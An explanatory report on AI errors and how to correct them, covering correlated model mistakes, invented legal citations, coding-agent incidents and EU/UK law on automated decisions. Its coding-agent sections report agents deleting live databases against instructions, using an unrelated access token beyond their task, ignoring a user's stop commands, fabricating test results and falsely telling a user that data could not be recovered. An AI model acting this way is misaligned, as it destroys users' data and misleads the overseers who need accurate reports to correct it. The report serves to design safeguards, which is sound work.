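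The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the chance that a checker will approve any given mistake is lower. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A second model answers the same questions and approves every answer that matches its own. It gets 20 wrong, including 15 that the first model also got wrong. At HELM's average rate, the models give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15, so the checker approves 9 of the first model's 30 mistakes. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, it would have approved only 5.

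The checker therefore catches 21 of the 30 errors instead of 25. It also rejects the 5 correct answers to questions that it alone got wrong. Judging by the checker's approvals, the office would think the first model was right 74% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they used real models as judges. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

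Extra rounds of checking do little to catch errors that every checker misses. Suppose a draft contains 50 errors, all checkers miss the same 10, and each independently catches 90% of the other 40. On average, one check leaves 14 errors and three leave about 10. If each checker instead independently caught 90% of all 50, three checks would leave an average of 0.05. Three rounds of AI review, such as Feldman described, may therefore catch few more errors than one.

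Kim and colleagues report similar evidence from Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a measure that also took account of the probabilities models gave to each answer and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Neither study tested whether a second model catches invented legal cases, and multiple-choice questions limit how two models can disagree.

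Correlated errors also matter when different organisations use the models. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor matches for the job, but applying to more firms would have done little for a good applicant whom the models underrated.

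A second model is much more useful if it has to retrieve each cited case and compare it with the draft, because the text of the case does not depend on what the first model learned. The second model could still misread the case in the same way as the first, so this check is more reliable for detecting invented cases than misreadings.

### Whether courts and software already solve the problem

Defenders of AI in legal work can point out that courts are designed to correct lawyers' errors. Opposing lawyers check each other's arguments, and judges can penalise carelessness. In her October ruling, Failla said that courts depend on lawyers to report an opponent's false citations, and she made sure that MacMull was paid for doing so.

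Ordinary software can also do the lookup, and Charlotin has built a citation checker. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A court could run every citation through a database before accepting a document, which might make invented cases rare in court even if language models kept producing them.

The software would have to compare names as well as reference numbers. The numbers attached to *El Gendi* and to Feldman's last invented case both belonged to real decisions, so a program that checked only whether the number existed would have accepted both citations. Westlaw and Lexis have sometimes linked an invented case to the real one with the same reference number. Some genuine decisions are missing from free databases, so the software would also raise false alarms.

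Looking up whether cited cases exist would do little about real cases cited for things they do not say. It might make those errors harder to notice, because the other side often learns from an invented case that nobody checked the brief. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that led to more than $110,000 in penalties and fees, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. Vaquill reports that the court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up. A lookup program that removed fake citations before filing could also leave unsupported statements in the brief, so it should instead return the draft to the lawyer and require a real source for each one.

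Much legal work never reaches a court. A client who gets a letter of advice based on an invented case has no opponent to look the case up, and may act on the advice without finding out that the case doesn't exist.

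## Coding agents and actions that cannot be undone

An invented case in a legal brief does little harm until a judge relies on it, so an opponent usually has time to look it up. Coding agents write software and run commands on working systems, where an error can do harm before anyone has time to catch it. Two incidents in which agents deleted live databases show what recovery depends on.

### Replit's deletion during a freeze

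In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had spent nine days using it to build an app for a database of business contacts, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and both the app and the database were on Replit's platform. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. When he came back, the agent had deleted the database, which held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

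The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that this should never have been possible. The agent also had orders to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). It showed Lemkin nothing, so he had no chance to intervene.

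Lemkin found the loss himself and asked the agent about it. The agent's reply confirmed that it had deleted the data without permission. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent also described itself as "panicking" when database queries came back empty. A language model generates such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of why it acted.

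The agent also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. Masad said that backups allowed a one-click restore, and Replit recovered the data. If Lemkin had given up because of the agent's false report, the data would have stayed lost even though the error was correctable.

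### Cursor's deletion in nine seconds

The second company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

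1. The agent found that its login credentials did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token (a password for software) and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

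The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its recent backups, because Railway stored them in the same place.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete volumes. He noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete.

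When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come only from the chatbot.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*.

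### Four kinds of failure after an error

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in a much larger set of incidents. They searched two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and read the sources behind 950 candidate records. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused a failure in its dealings with people. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants.

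The researchers classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved each time the system contributed something. In the other 242, classed as high autonomy, the agent made and carried out decisions itself while people delegated, approved or watched. The researchers identified 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels. Five, such as exceeding the task, arise while the agent is working, and three, such as emotional dependence, develop over longer use. The remaining four concern what happens after an error, and one incident can involve several of them.

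| Failure after an error | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected: nobody notices before the error affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention: people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Failed intervention or handover: an attempt to stop the agent or return control to a person does not work | 25 | 17 | 42 |
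| No effective repair: those affected cannot undo the action, correct it or get a remedy | 22 | 20 | 42 |

Wang and colleagues warn that these counts cover only publicly documented failures and do not show how common each kind is. Public records may overrepresent severe cases and consumer products, and they rarely include failures that an organisation caught internally. Somebody eventually noticed even the 152 errors counted as undetected. The search also missed some reported incidents. A check of 280 records it had passed over found 23 that qualified, which implies that it missed roughly 230 in all.

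Of the four failures, only the lack of time to intervene occurred mostly at high autonomy. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about its frequency but say the direction fits their explanation that an autonomous agent completes more steps between a person's checks. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the difference may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists report.

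Their examples show why each failure needs its own safeguard. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. Better testing could have caught the fault, but nobody noticed it before more than 170 apps went live with it, one of which exposed 18,697 user records.

In another case, a director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her emails. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on it following her instructions.

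### How to make actions reversible

Wang and colleagues argue that designers cannot add a way to undo an action once it has destroyed what is needed to reverse it. For example, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing a project's temporary files when it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Engineers therefore have to arrange for recovery before they give an agent access.

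A backup helps only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. PocketOS's recent backups failed that test, while Railway's off-site copies apparently passed it.

Even a safe backup lacks any changes made after it. A *transaction log*, which records every change to a database in order, can supply them. If an agent deletes a database at 3 p.m. and the last backup dates from midnight, an administrator can restore the midnight copy and replay the log up to 2:59 p.m. Crane's reconstruction from payment histories and emails was a slow, incomplete version of this procedure. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot erase it.

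Delayed deletion gives people time to change their minds. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it. The agent's command went through a different route, which deleted immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes a system that checks the user's authority, records the change and starts a process that waits before removing the data.

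The delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice the loss. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so if nobody had looked until Monday, a 48-hour delay would have ended. Delaying deletions also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites good records with bad ones.

With *staged changes*, an agent prepares its work and a person applies it to the live system. The software has to enforce this separation. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent to planning.

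Narrow permissions prevent some errors. For example, a token that can only change web domains cannot delete a database. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against its other instructions. Replit's agent had been given such a prohibition but could still take the prohibited actions.

A strict permission system can still fail if an agent runs with someone else's access. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Giving each agent its own, narrower account would avoid this. Railway now offers agents short-lived tokens that cover only what the user has agreed to, according to a summary of the company's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

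### Messages, payments and disclosures

Backups and logs can restore lost data, but they cannot take back what has already reached other people. When a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination. Deleting such a post stops new readers from seeing it but doesn't affect those who have already read or copied it.

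Reversing a payment usually requires someone else's cooperation. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. A shop or card company can refund a purchase like that. But when attackers tricked a trading agent into sending them about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, no bank could cancel the transfer.

Nothing can reverse a disclosure. Wang and colleagues describe how someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had left. A firm can use such a log to work out which customers to warn, and those customers can then change their passwords but not their dates of birth.

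An agent's actions can affect people who have never dealt with it. One agent, while testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list. It then reported that it could not restore her place, and she might not have known why she lost it.

An organisation can delay some of these actions so that a person has time to cancel them. For example, it can hold outgoing emails for an hour or schedule payments for the next day. The delay can cause problems when the message or payment is urgent. For confidential data, the main protection is to keep the agent from reading or sending records that its task doesn't require.

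### Delegation rules based on reversibility

Two proposals from 2026 would base the amount of supervision on whether people can check and undo an agent's work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, contrasts reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, with irreversible ones, such as sending it, making a trade or deleting a database. It proposes giving agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it proposes granting access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves.

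After a failure, the system can automatically give reversible work to another agent, but if the work is irreversible and important, it should stop or call a person. Tomašev and colleagues also want people to keep splitting a task until a person or an automatic test can check the result of each piece.

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers a more detailed scheme for office teams. A team rates each task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on similar tasks. Errors that stay inside the organisation and that staff can correct count as "low" consequence. The table shows three of the resulting rules.

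| Task and track record | Low consequences | Medium consequences | High consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, long good record | AI works alone within set limits | Person checks a sample | Person reviews every output |
| Partly defined, verifiable with effort, established record | Person reviews every output | Person reviews every output | Person does the work with AI help |
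| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Person does the work with AI help | Person does the work with AI help | No AI |

An AI gains more freedom after several cycles of work without a critical error, and loses it after a single critical error. Work where an error would be very serious always gets full review, however good the AI's record. Bara acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme in practice and that its thresholds are estimates. The DeepMind paper also proposes a design without reporting a trial.

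The PocketOS incident shows why rating whole tasks is not enough. The agent had a routine job in a testing environment, which a team might reasonably have rated as low risk, but it chose on its own to delete a volume. The rule therefore has to apply to each operation as well as to the task. The permissions that Tomašev and colleagues describe can do this, since they can let an agent read certain records but not change them.

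### Whether one error predicts the next

Supervision could also depend on how a session is going. If errors come in clusters, a person who sees one should take over or check more closely for a while. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether earlier errors help predict later ones. They compared pairs of forecasting models that were given the same information about the task, but one model in each pair was also given information about the agent's earlier errors.

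For the forecasts that used past errors, the researchers adapted a *Hawkes process*, in which

expected error rate = baseline rate + the remaining effects of past errors.

Each past error raises the expected rate, and its effect fades with time.

One set of records came from coding sessions. The researchers fitted the models to some sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. The other set covered 950 runs of multi-step tasks, with 9,017 decisions and 270 failures. In both sets, information about earlier errors improved the forecasts by more than chance would readily explain.

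The improvement in the second set was small. Yan and colleagues scored each forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. Knowing the history added about 4 points per 1,000 decisions, compared with a total score of about −135 for someone who knew only the overall failure rate of 3%.

The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for errors in the coding sessions are provisional. Errors may also cluster because some stretches of work are harder, without one error causing the next. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors cause later errors by planting mistakes in a model's earlier steps. The planted mistakes made later steps less accurate in ordinary models of various sizes, but not in the tested models that reason at length before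 answering. Newer agents may therefore be less prone to such chains of errors.

Earlier errors can be a useful warning when the session is long enough. Replit's agent had fabricated data and test results before it deleted the database, so Lemkin had reason to take away its access. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to take control. Yan and colleagues accept that permissions and separate environments come first, and that supervision deals with the remaining risks.

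### The cost of approving every step

The simplest safeguard is to require a person to approve everything an agent does, but this can take as much time as the agent saves. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for *Babysitting AI Agents*, and 4,367 of the posts described an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected. One user reported that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. Both results reflect users' impressions, and people who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated.

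Approval also becomes less effective when people have to give it constantly. Wang and colleagues note that a reviewer may start approving everything without looking, a form of automation bias. An agent may also skip the approval step, or the step may be missing for the operation that most needs it.

Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would take much less of a reviewer's time than asking before every action. If an agent takes 400 steps a day, approving each one at 30 seconds takes 200 minutes. If 4 of those steps are irreversible, spending five minutes on each of them takes 20 minutes and gives the reviewer ten times as long for each. This works only if the software recognises irreversible steps before they run. A command to delete a volume is easy to recognise, but a change to a login check that will expose private records looks like ordinary code.

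The reviewer also needs accurate information. The PocketOS agent apparently treated the volume it deleted as a test volume. If it had sent Crane a request to delete "a staging volume", he might have approved it. A useful request would have come from Railway's system and stated that the volume contained the live database and its backups. Crane wants every such request to require a confirmation that the agent cannot supply itself, such as a reply to a text message.

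### People delete databases too

Defenders of coding agents can point out that people make the same mistake. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume on 13 April and losing a live database. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes immediately and permanently. Eleven days later, the PocketOS agent used the same command. Railway therefore already knew that a single mistaken command could destroy a live database, and the delay it later introduced protects against mistakes by people as well as agents.

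The two mistakes still differ, because the customer meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. A person with mismatched credentials would probably have asked a colleague before using a token from an unrelated file to delete storage. The customer also reported the mistake accurately, giving the volume's ID and the approximate time, while Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information about recovery.

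Nobody has published the figures needed to compare how often people and agents delete databases by mistake. Even if agents do it more often, good recovery could matter more than the difference. Suppose people wrongly delete 1 database per 10,000 tasks and recover half of them, so they permanently lose 0.5. If agents wrongly delete 10 but a delay and separate backups save 99% of them, they permanently lose 0.1. The agents then look five times safer, but only because they have better safeguards. With the same safeguards, people would permanently lose 0.01.

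## European and British law on automated decisions

Two EU laws provide most of the legal safeguards when an organisation in Europe automates a decision about a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people challenge automated decisions. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on those who build and use certain AI systems. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, which it loosened in 2025. None of these laws sets a maximum error rate.

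### The right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions include refusing someone a loan or a benefit, but not recommending a film. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must ensure that the person can obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

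These rights help people correct decisions about themselves, which is the first half of correctability. Article 22 does not require the organisation to look for other people harmed by the same fault, and Robodebt showed that a faulty rule can stay in use for a long time despite successful appeals.

A person also can't use the right to contest if she doesn't know that software decided her case. Other GDPR articles therefore require organisations to tell people about such automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. This information helps her check her own case for mistakes, but it doesn't show whether there are any.

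Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might claim that a person made a decision when an employee had merely clicked "approve" on whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

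### Changes to Article 22 in Britain and the EU

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Organisations no longer need a contract, a law or consent to justify most automated decisions that have significant effects. The tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The safeguards that apply after a decision also remain. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she asks for it and let her contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement, so these rights still apply when an employee merely clicks to approve it.

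The reform therefore makes people's protection depend more on correcting errors afterwards. That may do little harm when the person can easily see that a decision is wrong. It protects a job applicant less well if software misreads her qualifications and rejects her, because she may assume that the employer found someone better.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a smaller change in November 2025. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. It is separate from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and rules on aviation and machinery but did not change the GDPR.

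### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people for credit or jobs, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

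The table matches the main duties to the tests they serve best.

| Article | Main duty | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider identifies foreseeable risks and reduces them | Anticipability |
| 12 | System automatically logs what it does | Detectability |
| 13 | Provider states the system's accuracy and limits | Anticipability |
| 14 | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Detectability and correctability |
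| 15 | System is accurate, consistent and resilient to faults | Error rate and anticipability |
| 20 | Provider repairs, withdraws or disables a system that breaks the rules | Correctability |
| 72 | Provider monitors performance after release | Detectability |
| 73 | Provider reports and investigates serious incidents | Detectability and correctability |
| 86 | Deployer explains a decision to the person affected | Detectability |

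Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, the provider must look for "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also use monitoring data to find other risks. A company that built the hospital algorithm under this rule would have had good reason to ask what medical costs leave out. The duty to look for foreseeable risks helps less with a fault like Waymo's, where two software features caused trouble only in combination, because the provider might not think of it until monitoring revealed it.

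The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) rates both of these, as well as how hard a fault is to detect. The Act handles detection through separate duties on logs, oversight and monitoring. A provider could therefore rate a rare fault as a small risk without considering whether anyone would notice it.

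Article 13 requires instructions that give the deployer the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may lead to harm. Where appropriate, they must also include its performance for particular groups of people. A bank could use this information to send some applications to its staff, as the office in the invented case did with claimants who had several jobs.

The logs that Article 12 requires let an investigator reconstruct what the system did, but somebody still has to establish whether it was wrong. This is hard in lending because a bank finds out which borrowers fail to repay but seldom learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model that keeps learning from the bank's own loans may go on making the same wrongful refusals because its data never includes evidence against them. Article 15 addresses a related danger by requiring providers of systems that keep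 learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data that the system later learns from.

The AI Omnibus removed one obstacle to finding bias. Audits like that of the hospital algorithm need data on race, which European law strictly protects. According to the regulation's preamble, providers of high-risk systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, may now do so too, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

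### Incident reports and corrective action

If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the EU AI Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to act immediately by bringing the system into compliance, or by withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. This duty covers correcting the system itself, which the GDPR's right to contest a decision does not.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to national authorities. A provider must normally report within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

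The shortest deadline thus depends partly on whether people can undo the damage. The Commission's draft guidance on these reports also asks organisations to consider whether environmental damage is reversible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

Under the definition quoted by Osborne Clarke, a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even without physical harm, so a credit model that discriminated against women could qualify. But the reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of the incident, so no report is due if nobody compares the refusals of women and men. To address this, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, though a provider that monitors only average accuracy could miss the discrimination.

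### Why the Act names no permitted error rate

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, says that this depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission's text of Article 9 requires providers to test a system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article gives no figure.

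A single legal limit on error rates would work badly. The mammogram program that missed every cancer would have met a 2% limit, since its error rate was 1%. A more detailed rule would need separate limits for misses and false alarms in each use, and would have to change as the technology improved.

The flexible standard has its own weakness, because a provider can choose an easy threshold. Fixing the threshold before the test at least prevents the provider from lowering it after a bad result. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using the principle from safety regulation that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this means that a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A provider that knew of a cheap way to remove half of the errors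 could then not defend its error rate merely by showing that people did worse.

Technical standards should eventually supply more detail. The European Union gives their late arrival as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

### When the duties apply

The AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the main high-risk duties, including Articles 9 to 15 and 20, to two later dates:

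- 2 December 2027 for separate systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include credit assessment, as National Law Review points out, and the previous date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

It is less clear when Articles 72, 73 and 86 apply. They are in a different chapter, for which the Omnibus sets no new date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date, 2 August 2026, has not changed for provisions without their own dates. On a literal reading, the duties to monitor, report and explain therefore already apply. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have been postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the three articles before December 2027.

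If a private bank installs a credit model before the new duties begin, the Act's high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption for older models spares banks from rebuilding those that work, but it also discourages banks from thoroughly redesigning flawed ones, since a redesign would bring them under the high-risk rules. A small repair would probably not count as a significant change.

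### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in Lyon applies online for a loan of €10,000 to buy a car, and the bank's software refuses her within seconds. A credit agency still lists a debt that she repaid two years ago. The GDPR already gives her a way to challenge the refusal:

1. The bank must tell her that software made the decision. When she asks how, she learns that an unpaid debt lowered her score.
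2. She asks for a person to review the case and sends proof that she repaid the debt. The bank normally has a month to respond.
3. A loan officer who has authority to change the result reads the proof and approves the loan.
4. She asks the credit agency to correct its record, so that the next lender does not repeat the mistake.
5. If the bank or the agency refuses, she can complain to the French data protection authority or go to court.

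Her case is favourable because she can see what is wrong and has a document to prove it, but she may have lost the car to another buyer in the meantime.

Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 500 people in a year, 50 of them contest the decision, and 40 succeed. The right to contest has then corrected 8% of the errors. If outdated debt records caused 300 of the 500 refusals, the bank could correct up to 300 errors by tracing the cause after the first few complaints and checking everyone it had refused for that reason. Article 22 doesn't require this. Once the AI Act's duties apply, monitoring might reveal the pattern, but the provider could argue that its model worked as designed and that the agency's data was at fault.

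If a loan officer sees a score but really weighs the woman's application before deciding, Article 22 may not apply. The European Commission's *Article 86* would then let her ask the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, stresses that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation. Article 86 also gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the refusal.

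In Manchester, the applicant could contest an automated refusal much as she could in Lyon, but the bank would not first have to justify using software alone. These rules would help her little if the software wrongly approved a loan she could not afford, because she would have no refusal to contest and the error might not be noticed until she missed a payment.

### Whether human overseers catch the errors

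In the Lyon case, the customer tells the loan officer what to look for, but an overseer under the European Commission's *Article 14* usually has to notice the error unaided. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, which the Meta director lacked when OpenClaw kept deleting her emails. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

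These rules give people the means to catch errors, but people may still miss them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restricted decisions that software makes alone. He found that the policies rarely cite evidence that human oversight works, and concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

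Green also objects that a requirement for oversight can do harm. It reassures the public about a faulty algorithm that the government should not have bought, and it lets the agency and the supplier blame a junior employee when something goes wrong. A human overseer who misses most errors could be worse than none if her presence persuaded an agency to install a system it would otherwise have rejected.

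The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reached a similar conclusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper sets out four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role, and any one of these can be missing even when the others are present.

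Information can mislead an overseer. In an experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 and described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions labelled as an AI system's, some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Explanations do not necessarily help. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

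Staff who are formally allowed to overrule a system may not be free to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

The EDPS also reports a more recent experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which the problem was the overseers' intentions. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that correction. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training people to notice biased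 recommendations would do little if they followed them anyway.

### When a fault tested child-welfare staff

The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from a technical fault in the Allegheny County tool that scores reports of child maltreatment for hotline staff. For a time, the fault caused errors in some of the data behind the scores, so the tool showed staff the wrong risk for some families.

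De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the episode in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff saw, to test whether staff treated wrong scores differently without being told which were wrong. Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

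The staff had two advantages that the radiologists lacked. They had evidence about the risk that did not depend on the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, and they had done the job before the tool existed. An overseer whose only evidence is the machine's output, or who has never made such decisions unaided, may do much worse. This lesson is more useful than a verdict for or against human oversight because an organisation can decide what its overseers see.

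Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, but this does not mean they caught every one. The result also comes from one kind of fault in one county, and that fault may have been unusually easy to notice. Removing the staff from these decisions would still have been a mistake, since the faulty scores would then have taken effect unchecked.

### How to measure an overseer's work

An organisation cannot judge the people overseeing an automated system by how often they agree with it. The EDPS cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates a woman's risk of further domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could reflect automation bias, but it would also be reasonable if the system were right 95% of the time.

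Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 60 are wrong, and each follows 950 of them.

| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong ones among those rejected | 45 | 3 |
| Right ones among those rejected | 5 | 47 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 104 |

The careful office removes two-thirds of the errors. The careless one does no better than it would by rejecting 50 recommendations at random, and it ends up with more errors than the machine would have made alone. An auditor could not tell the offices apart from the 95% figure alone, and would also need to know which recommendations were wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did.

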